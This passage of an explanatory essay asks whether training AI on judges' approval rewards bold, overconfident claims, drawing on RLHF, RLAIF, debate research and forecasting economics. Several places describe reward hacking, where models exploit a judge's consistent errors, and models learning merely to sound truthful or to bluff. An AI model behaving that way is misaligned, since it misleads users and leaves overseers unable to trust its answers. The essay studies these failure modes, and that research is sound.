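# Does judging AI by persuasiveness reward bold, overconfident claims?

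## What is rewarded when a judge's approval is the training signal

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they have a judge, either a person or another model, read answers and score them. They then train the system to get higher scores. A score that depends on the judge's impression, with no later check of whether the answer was true, is an approval reward. One worry about approval rewards is that they favour boldness, meaning firm wording, striking claims, and disagreement with what most people think.

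Suppose someone asks a model how fast a country's economy will grow next year, when published forecasts cluster around 2%. The model could say that growth will probably be near 2%, that such forecasts often miss by a point or more, and that a weak housing market makes a low figure more likely than a high one. Or it could say that the economy will stall, that housing will drag it down, and that other forecasters have missed this. The judge is not an economist, has five minutes, and won't see the growth figure for a year, so she has to choose without checking which answer is right. If she tends to prefer the firm one, training will make firm answers like it more common, whether or not economies are about to stall.

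### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a statistical imitation of many people. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people alternative answers, record which ones they prefer, and use the record to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A common way to fit the scores, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If people pick the firm growth forecast over the hedged one 70% of the time, the firm one ends up scoring about 0.85 higher, regardless of actual growth. Lambert notes that the preferred answer is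 often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a language model used a set of written principles to pick the better of two answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct version, in which a weaker model reads a solution to a mathematics problem and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75. The researchers had the right answers, but in the judged runs they used them only to measure the effects of training. The judge was told to assess correctness, but the reward depended on its opinion, which could be wrong. If the judge errs in a consistent direction, a model can raise its reward by exploiting those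 errors while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls, which is called reward hacking.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. For boldness, bias is probably the bigger problem, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while a small, consistent preference for confident wording does not.

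In consultancy, one AI argues to a judge with no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a worst case of RLHF, with people as well as a model playing the consultant. The consultant had read a story that the judge had not, and had to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. They reasoned that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. Forcing the consultant to lie makes the problem more pronounced than it would be in ordinary use. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use a milder version called open consultancy, in which the model works out its own answer and then defends it. They also note that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a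 right one only withholds a reward.

Debate adds an opponent. In the game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Kenton and colleagues, for example, give a critic 1 − r when the side defending the solution gets r. The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In the growth example, a critic might point out that housing slumps often pass without a recession, and the firm answer might then lose. But the critic can only change the judge's mind, and nobody in the game looks up the growth figure. In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), the researchers conceded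 that people may simply be poor judges, or may believe whatever they want to believe.

An outcome check would change the incentive more directly. This is any step that compares a claim with the truth and lets the result affect the reward. A rater who looks up a fact provides a partial check. RLHF, RLAIF, consultancy and debate can all run without any outcome check.

### Calibration

A speaker is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, 70% of the claims she makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true. She is overconfident if she is right less often than her stated confidence implies. To measure overconfidence, researchers group many claims by stated confidence and count the true ones in each group. Here is an invented record of 300 claims.

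| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Confidence minus share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 66 | 66% | −6 points |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% | +10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 75 | 75% | +20 points |

This speaker's average confidence is about 78%, but about 70% of her claims are true, so she is overconfident by 8 points overall. The gap is largest on the claims she sounds most sure of. Her expected calibration error, the average of the absolute gaps, is 12 points because it counts underconfidence as error too.

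Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, made such measurements on 11 models and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. But the models were not always overconfident. One test gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, and asks for a guess at their age at death and the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. When the margin was one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it was twenty years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

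A model can be overconfident on hard questions even if no judge rewarded it for that, so a gap between its confidence and its accuracy doesn't show that approval rewards are to blame. Comparing the model before and after training, or under different rewards, gives better evidence.

Calibration is also easy to fake. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) point out in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that a weather forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day will pass the test. That forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the equivalent for language models. A model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has zero calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The speaker in the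 table could bring its calibration error close to zero by stating 70% confidence all three hundred times.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids this by scoring each claim separately. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Suppose house prices have a 0.6 chance of falling next year. A model that states a probability of 0.6 scores 0.16 if prices fall and 0.36 if they don't, which averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A model that states a probability of 1 scores 0 if prices fall and 1 if they don't, which averages 0.40.

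With a squared penalty, reporting p when the true chance is q gives an average penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The q(1 − q) part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. The (p − q)² part is zero only when p equals q. The squared penalty is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between report and outcome, and the true chance were 0.6, reporting 0.6 would give an average penalty of 0.48 and reporting 1 would give 0.40, so the best policy would be to claim certainty.

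ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models and scored them this way. Someone who guesses at random, and admits it by stating 25%, scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103. Five did worse than the honest guesser, some of them with reasonable accuracy, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all of its answers came with a confidence either near 25% or above 80%.

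An approval reward gives no incentive to report the true probability. Experiments by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used both kinds of incentive. They scored the judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round, which is also a proper scoring rule. They scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability she gave to his answer. A debater who raised that probability from 50% to 90% improved his score from −1 to about −0.15, whether his answer was right or wrong.

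Checking answers against outcomes can still reward overconfidence. If the check marks answers only as right or wrong, admitting ignorance earns nothing, while a guess with any chance of being right does better on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument. Of the influential benchmarks it reviews, only WildBench gave even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty. So some bluffing probably has nothing to do with persuasion. Developers can build a proper scoring rule into the reward, but this has its own difficulties.

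### Overconfidence and exaggeration

A speaker can also be bold by choosing a surprising claim, however firmly she states it. Economists who study forecasters have a precise account of when that is an error. They start from the consensus, which is what an informed audience would expect before hearing the speaker (2% growth in the example). A forecaster with her own evidence should move some distance away from it. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) defines the honest forecast as an average of the consensus and the forecaster's private signal, each weighted in proportion to its precision. If the model's own analysis points to zero growth and deserves as much trust as the consensus, the honest forecast is 1%. Reporting a number further from the consensus than that, such as 0%, is exaggeration, while reporting one closer to the consensus, such as 1.75%,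 is herding.

To see how this differs from overconfidence, suppose the model's uncertainty about growth, after it has weighed everything, follows a normal curve centred on 1% with a standard deviation of one point. Growth then has a 38% chance of landing within half a point of 1%, a 24% chance of landing within half a point of 0%, and the same chance of landing within half a point of 2%.

| Growth will land within half a point of | Stated confidence | True chance | Error |
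|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 38% | None |
| 1% | 90% | 38% | Overconfidence |
| 0% | 24% | 24% | Exaggeration |
| 0% | 90% | 24% | Exaggeration and overconfidence |
| 2% | 90% | 24% | Herding and overconfidence |

A model that leads with zero growth and accurately gives it a 24% probability would pass any calibration test, but it has still passed over the most likely figure, presumably for a more interesting one. A model can also state the conventional figure with far too much certainty, which is overconfident without being contrarian. Contrarian overconfidence is the combination of the two, a claim that is both too far out and too firm, and it is what people usually have in mind when they worry about AI systems that learn to impress. Evidence that judges reward firm wording bears only on the overconfidence, not on the choice of a less likely claim.

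The model that gave 1% growth a 38% chance predicted half the consensus figure, but it made neither error. Marinovic and colleagues observe that honest predictions typically fall between what the public expects and what the forecaster's private evidence suggests, so a forecaster who really knows something will routinely disagree with the consensus. A single outcome doesn't show whether a forecast was overconfident. Even if the economy stalls, the model that gave zero growth a 90% chance was overconfident, because such claims come true about a quarter of the time. It would therefore be a mistake to simply penalise distance from the consensus, because that would teach models to herd and discourage the well-founded but surprising forecasts that make experts worth consulting.

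Overconfidence is much easier to detect than exaggeration, because a researcher needs only stated confidences and outcomes. To detect exaggeration, the researcher also needs to know the consensus and have some idea of what the speaker's evidence supported. With a language model, it is unclear what should count as private evidence, because so much of the consensus is already in its training data.

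Rewarding approval need not favour either overclaiming or excessive caution. A judge who knows the field may mark down an overclaim, an opponent may expose it, and many judges may prefer familiar answers to surprising ones. In economic models of forecasters, contests push claims away from the consensus, while concern for reputation sometimes pulls them back. The question is under what conditions judges score a firmer or more surprising answer higher than one that is equally likely to be right, and whether the model learns that preference in training.

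## How forecasting contests push claims away from the consensus

Suppose ten forecasters each report the chance that house prices will fall next year. The outcome counts as 1 if prices fall and 0 if they don't, and whoever reported the closest number wins a prize. Ties split the prize equally. All ten have studied the same data and believe the chance is 0.6. If they all report 0.6, they tie whatever happens, and each gets a tenth of the prize. But if one of them reports 1 instead, she wins the whole prize if prices fall and nothing if they don't. She therefore expects 0.6 of the prize, six times what she would get by reporting 0.6.

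Against nine honest rivals, a report of 0.61 would do just as well. But her rivals can work this out too. Someone will report 0.62 to beat 0.61, someone else will go below 0.6 to win if prices hold up, and the reports will keep moving apart until they reach 0 and 1. In one stable arrangement, six forecasters report 1 and four report 0. Each of the six expects 0.6/6 of the prize and each of the four expects 0.4/4, which is a tenth in both cases. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report.

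| Move by one forecaster | Expected share before | Expected share after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | 0.6/6 = 0.100 | 0.4/5 = 0.080 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.4/4 = 0.100 | 0.6/7 = 0.086 |
| From either end to 0.6 | 0.100 | 0 |

The last row shows the harshest result. A forecaster who goes back to her honest estimate of 0.6 never wins, because someone at one end of the range is always closer to the outcome.

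The six who report 1 are just too sure of the outcome that everyone expects. The four who report 0 are contrarian as well as overconfident. They claim to be certain that prices won't fall, while privately thinking that prices probably will, and such claims come true 40% of the time. Better data about house prices wouldn't help, because none of the ten has a false belief. Paying each of them by the Brier score would help, because a report of 0 then carries an average penalty of 0.60, against 0.24 for an honest report of 0.6.

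### Disagreement without any difference of opinion

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out the general version of this example. In their model, all forecasters know the true probability f(x) of every possible growth figure x and the number of forecasters, n(x), who choose it. Employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which is shared among those who named the right figure. A forecaster who cares only about publicity looks for the figure with the highest f(x)/n(x). If that ratio is higher at 1% than at 2%, such forecasters move from 2% to 1% until the ratios are equal. With N of these forecasters, the movement stops when n(x) = N·f(x), so the distribution of forecasts matches the probability distribution.

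Suppose a hundred such forecasters agree that growth has a 10% chance of being zero, a 25% chance of being 1%, a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 3% and a 5% chance of being 4%. Forty of them will forecast 2%, and ten will forecast zero, although each of those ten thinks zero growth is only 10% likely. Someone reading a survey of their forecasts would think they were deeply divided about the economy, even though they all assign the same probabilities to growth.

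In a model by Laster and colleagues, forecasters whose employers pay only for accuracy, measured by squared error, all forecast the mean. If pay also depends on publicity, those whose wages depend on it most stray furthest from the mean. Laster and colleagues checked this against twenty years of growth forecasts in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, sorting the forecasters into six industries. Economists at banks and industrial companies, whose employers presumably want accurate numbers for planning, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who need to advertise themselves, produced the outliers. Many forecasters strayed far and often, even though the consensus was more accurate than almost all of them. The pattern fits the model but doesn't prove it, because independent forecasters may also differ from bank economists in temperament or method.

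Press coverage strengthens the incentive. *Business Week* ran a write-up and a photograph of the economist whose forecast had come closest the year before, and Laster and colleagues note that reporters have good reasons not to publicize the worst performers. So a mid-ranked forecaster is hurt little more by missing badly than by missing narrowly.

### When forecasters have evidence of their own

Real forecasters have different information, which the contest model of Ottaviani and Sørensen represents with private signals. The forecasters share a prior for the outcome, a normal distribution with mean m (the consensus) and precision v, where precision is one divided by the variance. Each also receives a private signal s, which equals the truth plus random noise with precision t. They submit their forecasts at the same time, and the forecast closest to the truth wins. With a very large number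 of contestants, a forecaster wins only if she is exactly right, and she shares the prize with everyone else who is. Her expected payoff is the chance that her forecast is right, divided by the number of others who will be right if it is.

An example shows why honesty fails here. Suppose the consensus is m = 0, t = v = 1, and a forecaster's signal is 2. Her honest forecast is 1, halfway between the consensus and the signal. That is the peak of her bell curve, where the curve is almost flat, so moving to 1.1 lowers her chance of being right by only 1%. But if everyone else is honest, their forecasts cluster around the consensus, and about 10% fewer of them will be right if the truth is 1.1 than if it is 1. Her expected prize therefore rises by about a tenth. If she moves half as far, the loss shrinks to a quarter but the gain only to a half. Economists call this a first-order gain against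 a second-order loss. Because of it, some small step away from the consensus always raises her expected prize.

With these numbers, her best reply to honest rivals is in fact to report 2, her raw signal, and ignore the consensus altogether. If her signal were much less precise than the consensus (v more than about 1.6 times t), there would be no best reply at all, because she would always want to go further out. But her rivals exaggerate as well. This thins out the crowd near the consensus and weakens her reason to flee it. The process settles at a weight on the signal of

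(√(t² + 4vt) − t) / 2v,

compared with the honest weight of t/(t + v). When t = v = 1, the contest weight is 0.618 and the honest weight is 0.5. A forecaster with a signal of 10 would honestly forecast 5 but submits 6.18. (A signal of 10 would be freakishly rare with these precisions, but it makes the weights easy to read.) In the earlier growth example, the contest forecast would be about 0.76%, against an honest 1%.

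This looks fairly harmless when the forecaster knows as much as the consensus does. Averaged over all the signals she might receive, her mean squared error rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. The same formulas give very different results for forecasters who know less. In this table the consensus has a precision of 1, so someone who repeated it would have a mean squared error of 1.00.

| Precision of own signal | Honest weight | Contest weight | Squared error, honest | Squared error, contest |
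|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.72 |

Contestants who know a lot hardly distort their forecasts. Those with information of their own that is a quarter as precise as the consensus lose nearly all the benefit of having it, and those who know next to nothing do much worse than if they had repeated the consensus. So if a contest like this also attracts badly informed people, they will tend to make the boldest departures from what the evidence supports.

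Exaggeration harms people who hear a single forecast and take it at face value. A reader who understands the contest can correct for it, because she knows how much weight the forecaster put on the private signal and can work backwards from the forecast to that signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that a rational market would do the same. Exaggeration can even make the average of many forecasts more accurate. In a large crowd, the noise in the private signals cancels out, but the average of honest forecasts is still too close to the consensus, and exaggeration moves it away. With t = v = 1, the squared error of the crowd's average forecast falls from 0.25 under honesty to about 0.15 under the contest.

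The model has limits that matter for judging AI systems. It assumes that the truth is always revealed and that only forecasts matching it can win the prize. A contestant gains from standing out only when she is right, so the model doesn't describe a judge who rewards a striking claim and never learns whether it was true. Forecasts in the model are numbers with no stated confidence, so it predicts exaggeration but has no bearing on overconfidence. The exaggeration also depends on forecasters sharing some information; without it, everyone reports honestly. Finally, the prize depends only on rank, and forecasters who also want to appear skilled may stay close to the consensus instead.

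### What changes with two contestants

The model also assumes many contestants, and with only two the result can reverse. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that without private signals, the contest is the same as Harold Hotelling's 1929 location game, in which sellers choose where to stand along a street and each customer goes to the nearest one. Two sellers end up side by side at the median customer, and two equally informed forecasters both end up at the median outcome, which growth is equally likely to land above or below. If one forecasts the median, the other can't do better than to match it. A lower forecast would win only when growth fell below the midpoint between the two forecasts, which happens less than half the time.

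In the house-price contest, the outcome is either 0 or 1, and 1 has a 0.6 chance, so the median outcome is 1. Two forecasters would therefore both report 1 and split the prize, since either would lower their expected share from 0.5 to 0.4 by reporting anything lower. Having only two players removes the incentive to be contrarian, but the reports are just as overconfident as before. A third player restores that incentive, because if all three report 1, each expects a third of the prize, and one of them can raise that to 0.4 by switching to 0.

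### Contests over probabilities

Many forecasting competitions ask for probabilities, add up each contestant's score under a proper scoring rule, and give the prize to the highest total. Because the prize depends on rank, contestants may improve their chances of winning by misreporting their beliefs. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, and another believes it has a 0.9 chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has a 0.8 chance. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) had earlier analysed forecasters who care about both their score and a bonus for being best. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise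 the result, forecasters who are trying to outrank each other typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs a yearly contest to predict the games of the main US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a single winner can make honesty strictly best for every belief a contestant might hold. There are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many patterns of winning and losing, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. They avoid this problem by drawing the winner in a lottery that gives more accurate forecasters a better chance.

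Gaming does not always fade as the number of questions grows, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Organisers have often assumed that it does, because skill then outweighs luck. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and her rivals know nothing, so they report 0.5 throughout. Suppose the true probabilities are all 0.9. If she reports 0.9, she beats her rivals as long as more than 70% of the events happen. If she reports 0.7, the threshold falls to 60%. Reporting 0.7 worsens her expected score but makes her rivals less likely to win by luck. The strongest contestant therefore moves towards the consensus, and she still has a reason to do so when there are very many events.

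Weak forecasters have the opposite incentive, since they can win only by taking a long shot. Monroe and colleagues solve a contest over one event between an expert who knows the true chance and a rival who knows nothing. If the true chance is 0.2, the expert reports 0. A rival who honestly reports 0.5 wins 20% of the time. If he instead flips a coin to choose between reporting 0 and 1, he wins 35% of the time. For two contestants of similar skill, each unsure what the other will report, the researchers prove that honesty is close to optimal. They expect this not to hold among many good forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others and so again has a reason to gamble.

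### How to detect exaggeration

None of this shows that professional forecasters do exaggerate. Their private signals are invisible, so economists check whether forecasts predict their own errors.

Set the consensus m to zero and suppose a forecaster puts weight F on her signal, so that her forecast is f = F·s. If x is the truth, her error is f − x. The covariance between the forecast and the error is F²(1/v + 1/t) − F/v, which rearranges to

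F · (t + v)/(tv) · [F − t/(t + v)].

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so the sign depends on whether F is above or below the honest weight t/(t + v). An exaggerator's forecasts correlate positively with her errors. She tends to be too high when she goes above the consensus and too low when she goes below it. For a herder, the correlation is negative. For an honest forecaster it is zero, because she would already have corrected any error she could predict from her own forecast.

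The test is harder to apply in practice, partly because researchers have to reconstruct what the consensus was on the day of the forecast. Forecasters also tend to miss the same recessions, so thirty wrong forecasts for one year are closer to one independent mistake than to thirty. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that these shared errors led Keane and Runkle, two economists who defended the honesty of professional forecasts, to doubt that the measured biases were statistically significant.

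### What forecasters do

Marinovic and colleagues fitted a version of the contest model to 1,318 forecasts of US output growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasters put a weight of about 0.27 on their private signals, twice the honest weight of 0.13. With the estimated precisions, the weight in a pure contest would be about 0.32, so the forecasters exaggerated a little less than the theory predicts. The difference from the honest weight was statistically significant, but the calculation treated the forecasts as independent of each other, an assumption Keane and Runkle objected to.

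The largest body of evidence comes from stock analysts, who forecast company earnings. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Zitzewitz (2001) and Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) as finding a strong positive correlation between forecasts and errors. Zitzewitz estimated that analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4, so an analyst whose evidence justified a forecast one cent above the consensus would forecast about 2.4 cents above it. Bernhardt and colleagues counted how often analysts overshot. An honest analyst should overshoot about half the time, whether her forecast is above or below the consensus, but they found that analysts overshot in the direction of their own information more than half the time.

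Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, used both methods on 1,367,599 forecasts that 5,306 analysts made between 1985 and 2001. For every cent that an analyst departed from the consensus, the forecast was wrong by an average of 0.19 cents in the same direction. If h is the honest weight and k the weight an analyst actually uses, this slope should equal 1 − h/k, so analysts gave their own information about 1.23 times the weight it deserved, far below 2.4. The contest formula also gives 0.19 when t = v, though nobody knows the analysts' precisions and the match is probably a coincidence. Analysts overshot only 50.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from honest forecasts. The typical analyst seems to exaggerate only slightly, with larger misjudgements pulling up the average.

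The overall figures also hide a large difference between good news and bad.

| Forecast relative to consensus | Error per cent of departure | Share that overshot |
|---|---|---|
| Above | 0.75 | 67.4% |
| Below | −0.14 | 41.2% |
| All | 0.19 | 50.6% |

Analysts moved their forecasts much too far from the consensus when they had good news and not far enough when they had bad news. The contest model can't produce this pattern, because it treats forecasts above and below the consensus alike. Chen and Jiang think analysts were trying to please the managers of the companies they covered, and found the pattern was stronger when an analyst's employer had investment banking business with the company. So part of what looks like analysts trying to stand out from each other may be an attempt to please managers.

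Other researchers have found herding. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found that share prices react more when an analyst's buy or sell recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it, as one would expect if investors know that analysts usually stay close to the consensus. This contradicts the earnings studies less directly than it seems to, because recommendations offer less of a contest to win. A company publishes its earnings on a known date, and everyone can then see whose forecast was closest, but no such date settles whether a recommendation was right.

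Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, describe two further studies of earnings forecasts. In one, forecasts were much closer to each other than to actual earnings. In the other, about 75% of analysts herded and about 10% did the reverse. The clustering is weak evidence of herding, because honest forecasters in the Ottaviani and Sørensen model also cluster when their private information is poor. For these honest forecasters, the ratio of squared error to the variance of forecasts is one divided by the weight their own evidence deserves. They would therefore produce the ratio of about 5 that Gualdi and De Martino quote if that weight were one fifth. The 75% estimate is harder to reconcile with the studies that found exaggeration.

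Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other’s*, found that when one analyst published a forecast a cent above another's, the second analyst raised theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. This may just be sensible learning from a colleague, and they found no support for either herding or exaggeration driven by career concerns.

Even where exaggeration is real, the test doesn't show why forecasters exaggerate. A forecaster who sincerely overrates her own evidence will also put too much weight on it, and Marinovic and colleagues accept that their results fit this explanation too. Chen and Jiang tried to separate the two explanations. They measured an analyst's ability by how often his forecasts pulled the consensus towards the earnings that the company later reported, which depends on how good his information is and not on how much he exaggerates. If analysts exaggerate because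 past success has made them overconfident, exaggeration should rise with their track record but be unrelated to true ability among analysts with similar records. Instead, the less able of these analysts exaggerated more. Analysts also exaggerated more about heavily traded shares, where a dramatic forecast can bring in more commission. Chen and Jiang conclude that incentives matter more than self-deception, although commissions and a wish to look able are different incentives from a contest prize.

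Economists disagree about the same question in macroeconomic forecasts. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react to news, which they interpret as a bias in how people form beliefs. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, separated public news from private news in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US survey. Forecasters gave too much weight to their own information and too little to the previous round's consensus, which all of them had seen. A general tendency to over-react would have led them to give too much weight to both. A wish to stand out explains the difference, because using information that everybody has doesn't set a forecaster apart. The survey is anonymous, which should weaken that wish, but Gemmi and Valchev present evidence that respondents submit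 the same forecasts they have already prepared for surveys that print their names.

Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that equations that predict forecast errors in past data often perform poorly on new data, so some of the biases measured by these regressions may be chance features of the sample.

Gemmi and Valchev's best evidence on forecasters' motives is a comparison with the US Federal Reserve. Fed staff forecast the same variables for internal use, and the Fed keeps these forecasts private for five years, so the staff have no audience to impress. Their forecasts showed neither over-reaction nor under-reaction to any kind of news. The comparison is imperfect because Fed staff work together, and colleagues may talk each other out of overly enthusiastic views that a lone forecaster would publish.

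## When a wish to look able leads experts to exaggerate or play safe

Most experts, unlike the Fed's staff, have an outside audience to impress, but few compete for a prize with written rules. Clients, employers and readers judge how much an expert knows, and they hire, promote or quote her accordingly. Economists have built many models of this situation. Some predict exaggeration and others predict excessive caution, depending mostly on whether the audience eventually learns the truth and whether the expert knows how good her own information is.

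### Playing safe when the truth will come out

Alongside their contest model, Ottaviani and Sørensen developed a theory of reputation. A forecaster again combines the consensus with a private signal, but nobody, including her, knows how precise her signals are. The audience infers her signal from her forecast and later compares that signal with the truth. The closer the two are, the more able the audience thinks she is.

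Suppose the consensus is 0, a forecaster's signal is 10 and the two deserve equal weight, so her honest forecast is 5. If the audience expects honesty, it will infer from a forecast of 5 that her signal was 10. But she expects the truth to be near 5, so a signal of 10 will probably look far off. She would look better informed if the audience thought her signal was 5, and she can give that impression by forecasting 2.5, as an honest forecaster with that signal would. If both precisions are 1, this cuts the expected squared gap between her apparent signal and the truth from 25.5 to 0.5, but raises the expected squared error of the forecast itself from 0.5 to 6.75.

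This happens because the audience wants to know how much she found out for herself and is clever enough to strip out what she took from the consensus. If it judged her only by how close her forecast came to the outcome, she would do best to report honestly. She also has no reason to shade her forecast if there is no public information to draw on.

An audience that understands this will infer a signal of 10 again when it hears 2.5, so she will then want to forecast 1.25, and so on towards zero. Economists call her statements cheap talk because they affect her payoff only through what the audience concludes from them. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) shows that full honesty breaks down in this way for almost any combination of prior beliefs and payoffs when signals vary continuously. Their *Professional Advice* (2002) says that an expert can still credibly convey the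 direction of her information, but not its intensity.

In the example, she can say only "above the consensus" or "below it". An audience that hears "above" will expect the truth to be about 0.56, whether her signal was 10 or 0.1. The mean squared error is 0.68, compared with 0.50 if she reported honestly and 0.53 in the forecasting contest with the same precisions. The covariance test for herding would not detect the problem, because these coarse forecasts don't correlate with their own errors.

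In a better-known theory of herding, by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), two managers make investment decisions one after the other. Able managers tend to receive the same signals, while weak ones receive unrelated noise. In the extreme case where able managers all see the same thing, two who disagree can't both be able, so the second manager copies the first and ignores her own evidence. Marinovic and colleagues point out that this kind of herding requires a predecessor to copy, while the forecaster who says 2.5 would do so even if she were the only forecaster.

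### Exaggerating when the truth stays hidden

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. She knows how precise her information is. The evaluator sees her decisions but never their outcomes, so this model is the closest to an approval reward.

A simple example shows why an expert who wants to look able exaggerates. Suppose the truth varies around a consensus of 0 with a variance of 1. Able experts have good signals and rightly give them a weight of 0.8, while weak experts have poor signals and rightly give them 0.4. Honest reports then have a variance of 0.8 from able experts and 0.4 from weak ones. Able experts say surprising things more often because they have learned more. If half of all experts are able and the audience expects honesty, it can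 estimate an expert's ability from her report's distance from the consensus alone.

| Distance of report from consensus | Chance that the expert is able |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 1.5 | 74% |
| 2 | 90% |

A weak expert with a signal of 0.75 should report 0.3, and the audience would then give her a 43% chance of being able. If she reports 1.5 instead, the audience gives her a 74% chance. She faces no penalty for exaggerating, because nobody will ever compare her report with the truth. She also has no reason to stop at 1.5, since a report of 3 would raise her chance above 99%.

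In Prendergast and Stole's model, the manager's exaggeration is limited because she is making an actual investment, and one that is far too large or too small loses money. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that this direct stake in the decision also lets the evaluator infer her information from her choices. An expert who only talks has no such stake, so only the audience's scepticism limits her exaggeration.

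The result also depends on her knowing her own ability. An expert who doesn't know it gives every signal the same weight, so the audience can work out her raw signal from her report. Weak experts' raw signals contain more noise, so they vary more (a variance of 2.5 in the example, against 1.25 for able experts). The audience would therefore think her less likely to be able if her signal appeared to be 3 (a 19% chance) and more likely if it appeared to be 0 (59%), so she does best to repeat the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues reach the same conclusion about forecasters who care only about reputation and whose audience never sees the truth.

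So a surprising statement suggests knowledge if the audience thinks the speaker has already discounted her evidence for its weaknesses, and noise if it thinks she hasn't.

The same reasoning applies to firm wording. Suppose the consensus gives house prices an even chance of rising, and the evidence points the right way 80% of the time for able experts and 60% of the time for weak ones. Honest able experts will say they are 80% sure, and honest weak ones will say 60%. A weak expert who says 80% looks like an able one, but only 60% of her claims come true. She is overconfident by 20 points without having departed from the consensus, which favoured neither answer.

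Prendergast and Stole find that the manager eventually becomes too conservative and won't change her investments in response to new information, which makes her one of the "jaded old-timers" of the title. In the example, suppose that both kinds of expert privately learn the exact truth a year later, while the audience still doesn't. Able experts started closer to the truth, so their honest revisions have a variance of only 0.2, against 0.6 for weak experts. If the audience again starts from even odds, it gives an expert who revises by a full point a 25% chance of being able, and one who changes nothing a 63% chance. An expert therefore has a reason to defend a position she knows is wrong. This can reverse if able people's information improves faster than other people's, since a change of mind may then be a sign of ability.

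### How far a later check restrains exaggeration

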